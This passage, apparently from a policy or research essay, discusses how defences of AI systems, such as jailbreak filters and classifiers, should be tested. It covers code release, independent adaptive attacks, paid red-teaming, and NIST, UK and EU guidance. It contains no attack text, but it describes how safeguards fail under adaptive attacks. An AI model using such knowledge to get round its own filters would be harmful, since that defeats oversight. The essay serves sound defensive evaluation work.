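Outsiders need a defence's code to check its claims. Seven of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner studied in 2017 had no public code, even after the developers were contacted. For language model defences, Nasr and colleagues recommend releasing the code and giving people an easy way to try prompts. They also advise developers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, since developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

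Even when developers have tried to break their own defence, an independent test can find it less robust than they reported. CCAT did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its original paper, and they attribute the difference to their stronger attacks. But they were comparing CCAT with their own defence, so a team with no stake in either would provide a better check. That team should send the inputs that beat the defence to its developers, who can confirm that they work or point out a mistake in the test.

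Commercial systems are harder for outsiders to test. Schwinn and colleagues left them out partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. A company that wants independent checks has to give testers accounts it will not suspend.

Companies can also pay people to attack a system, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Prizes attract skilled attackers, but the company sets the rules and may decide what to publish. Alongside the result, it should therefore report how many people took part, how many hours they spent, what access they had and what counted as success. If few people tried, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the system is robust.

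When someone breaks a defence, the original paper needs a visible correction, because its readers may never see the paper that reports the attack. NIST's web page for its own taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists a corrected version from April 2025 and an error that NIST found in June. Those corrections were minor, but the same kind of notice could link to an attack, name the version of the defence it broke and replace the refuted figure.

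### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary, recommends that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves and measure robustness together with properties such as accuracy. It sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. For systems that read untrusted text, it suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible and limit what an affected model can do. It also advises organisations to consider measures beyond adversarial testing, since most defences have no proof of robustness.

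In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards, including filters. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument, based on test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute also tests developers' safeguards itself.

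The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must set acceptable levels of risk before release and have independent outside evaluators test their models. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version kept the requirement for outside evaluation despite earlier talk of dropping it. According to an online wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt from this requirement if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption is risky for filters, because two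 systems with similar scores on a fixed set of attacks may differ greatly in how well they withstand an adaptive attack.

### Objections to stricter testing

The first objection is that thorough testing takes too much time and money. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that trying to break a new defence is often difficult and slow, and that comparing several properties at once adds to the expense. Few university groups can recruit hundreds of attackers or pay for thousands of human labels. But some checks need few resources. Gao ran every test of the judges on a single free graphics processor, and researchers can separate a filter's blocks from a model's refusals using answers they have already stored. A team without the resources for a strong attack can still publish its defence with a narrower claim.

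A second objection is that published attacks help attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their attack algorithm, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous, because companies would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. The risk of misuse is greater for a working jailbreak than for an altered photograph in a research dataset, since anyone can copy the jailbreak into a live system. Researchers can reduce this risk by warning the developer first and by publishing the method and success rates without the harmful text. Gao, for example, released the test code but not the labelled answers.

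Critics can also argue that a partial defence is valuable because many real attackers are unsophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than optimisation. The company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition identity checks in the second half of 2020, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

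This is good evidence that stopping simple attacks matters, but it is little evidence of how common sophisticated ones are. The phishing study covered only samples that the detector had found uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that the detector confidently accepted. A developer can reasonably claim that a detector stops cropped and blurred images, and can test this with a fixed set of them. Claiming that it also stops attackers who study the detector requires an adaptive test.
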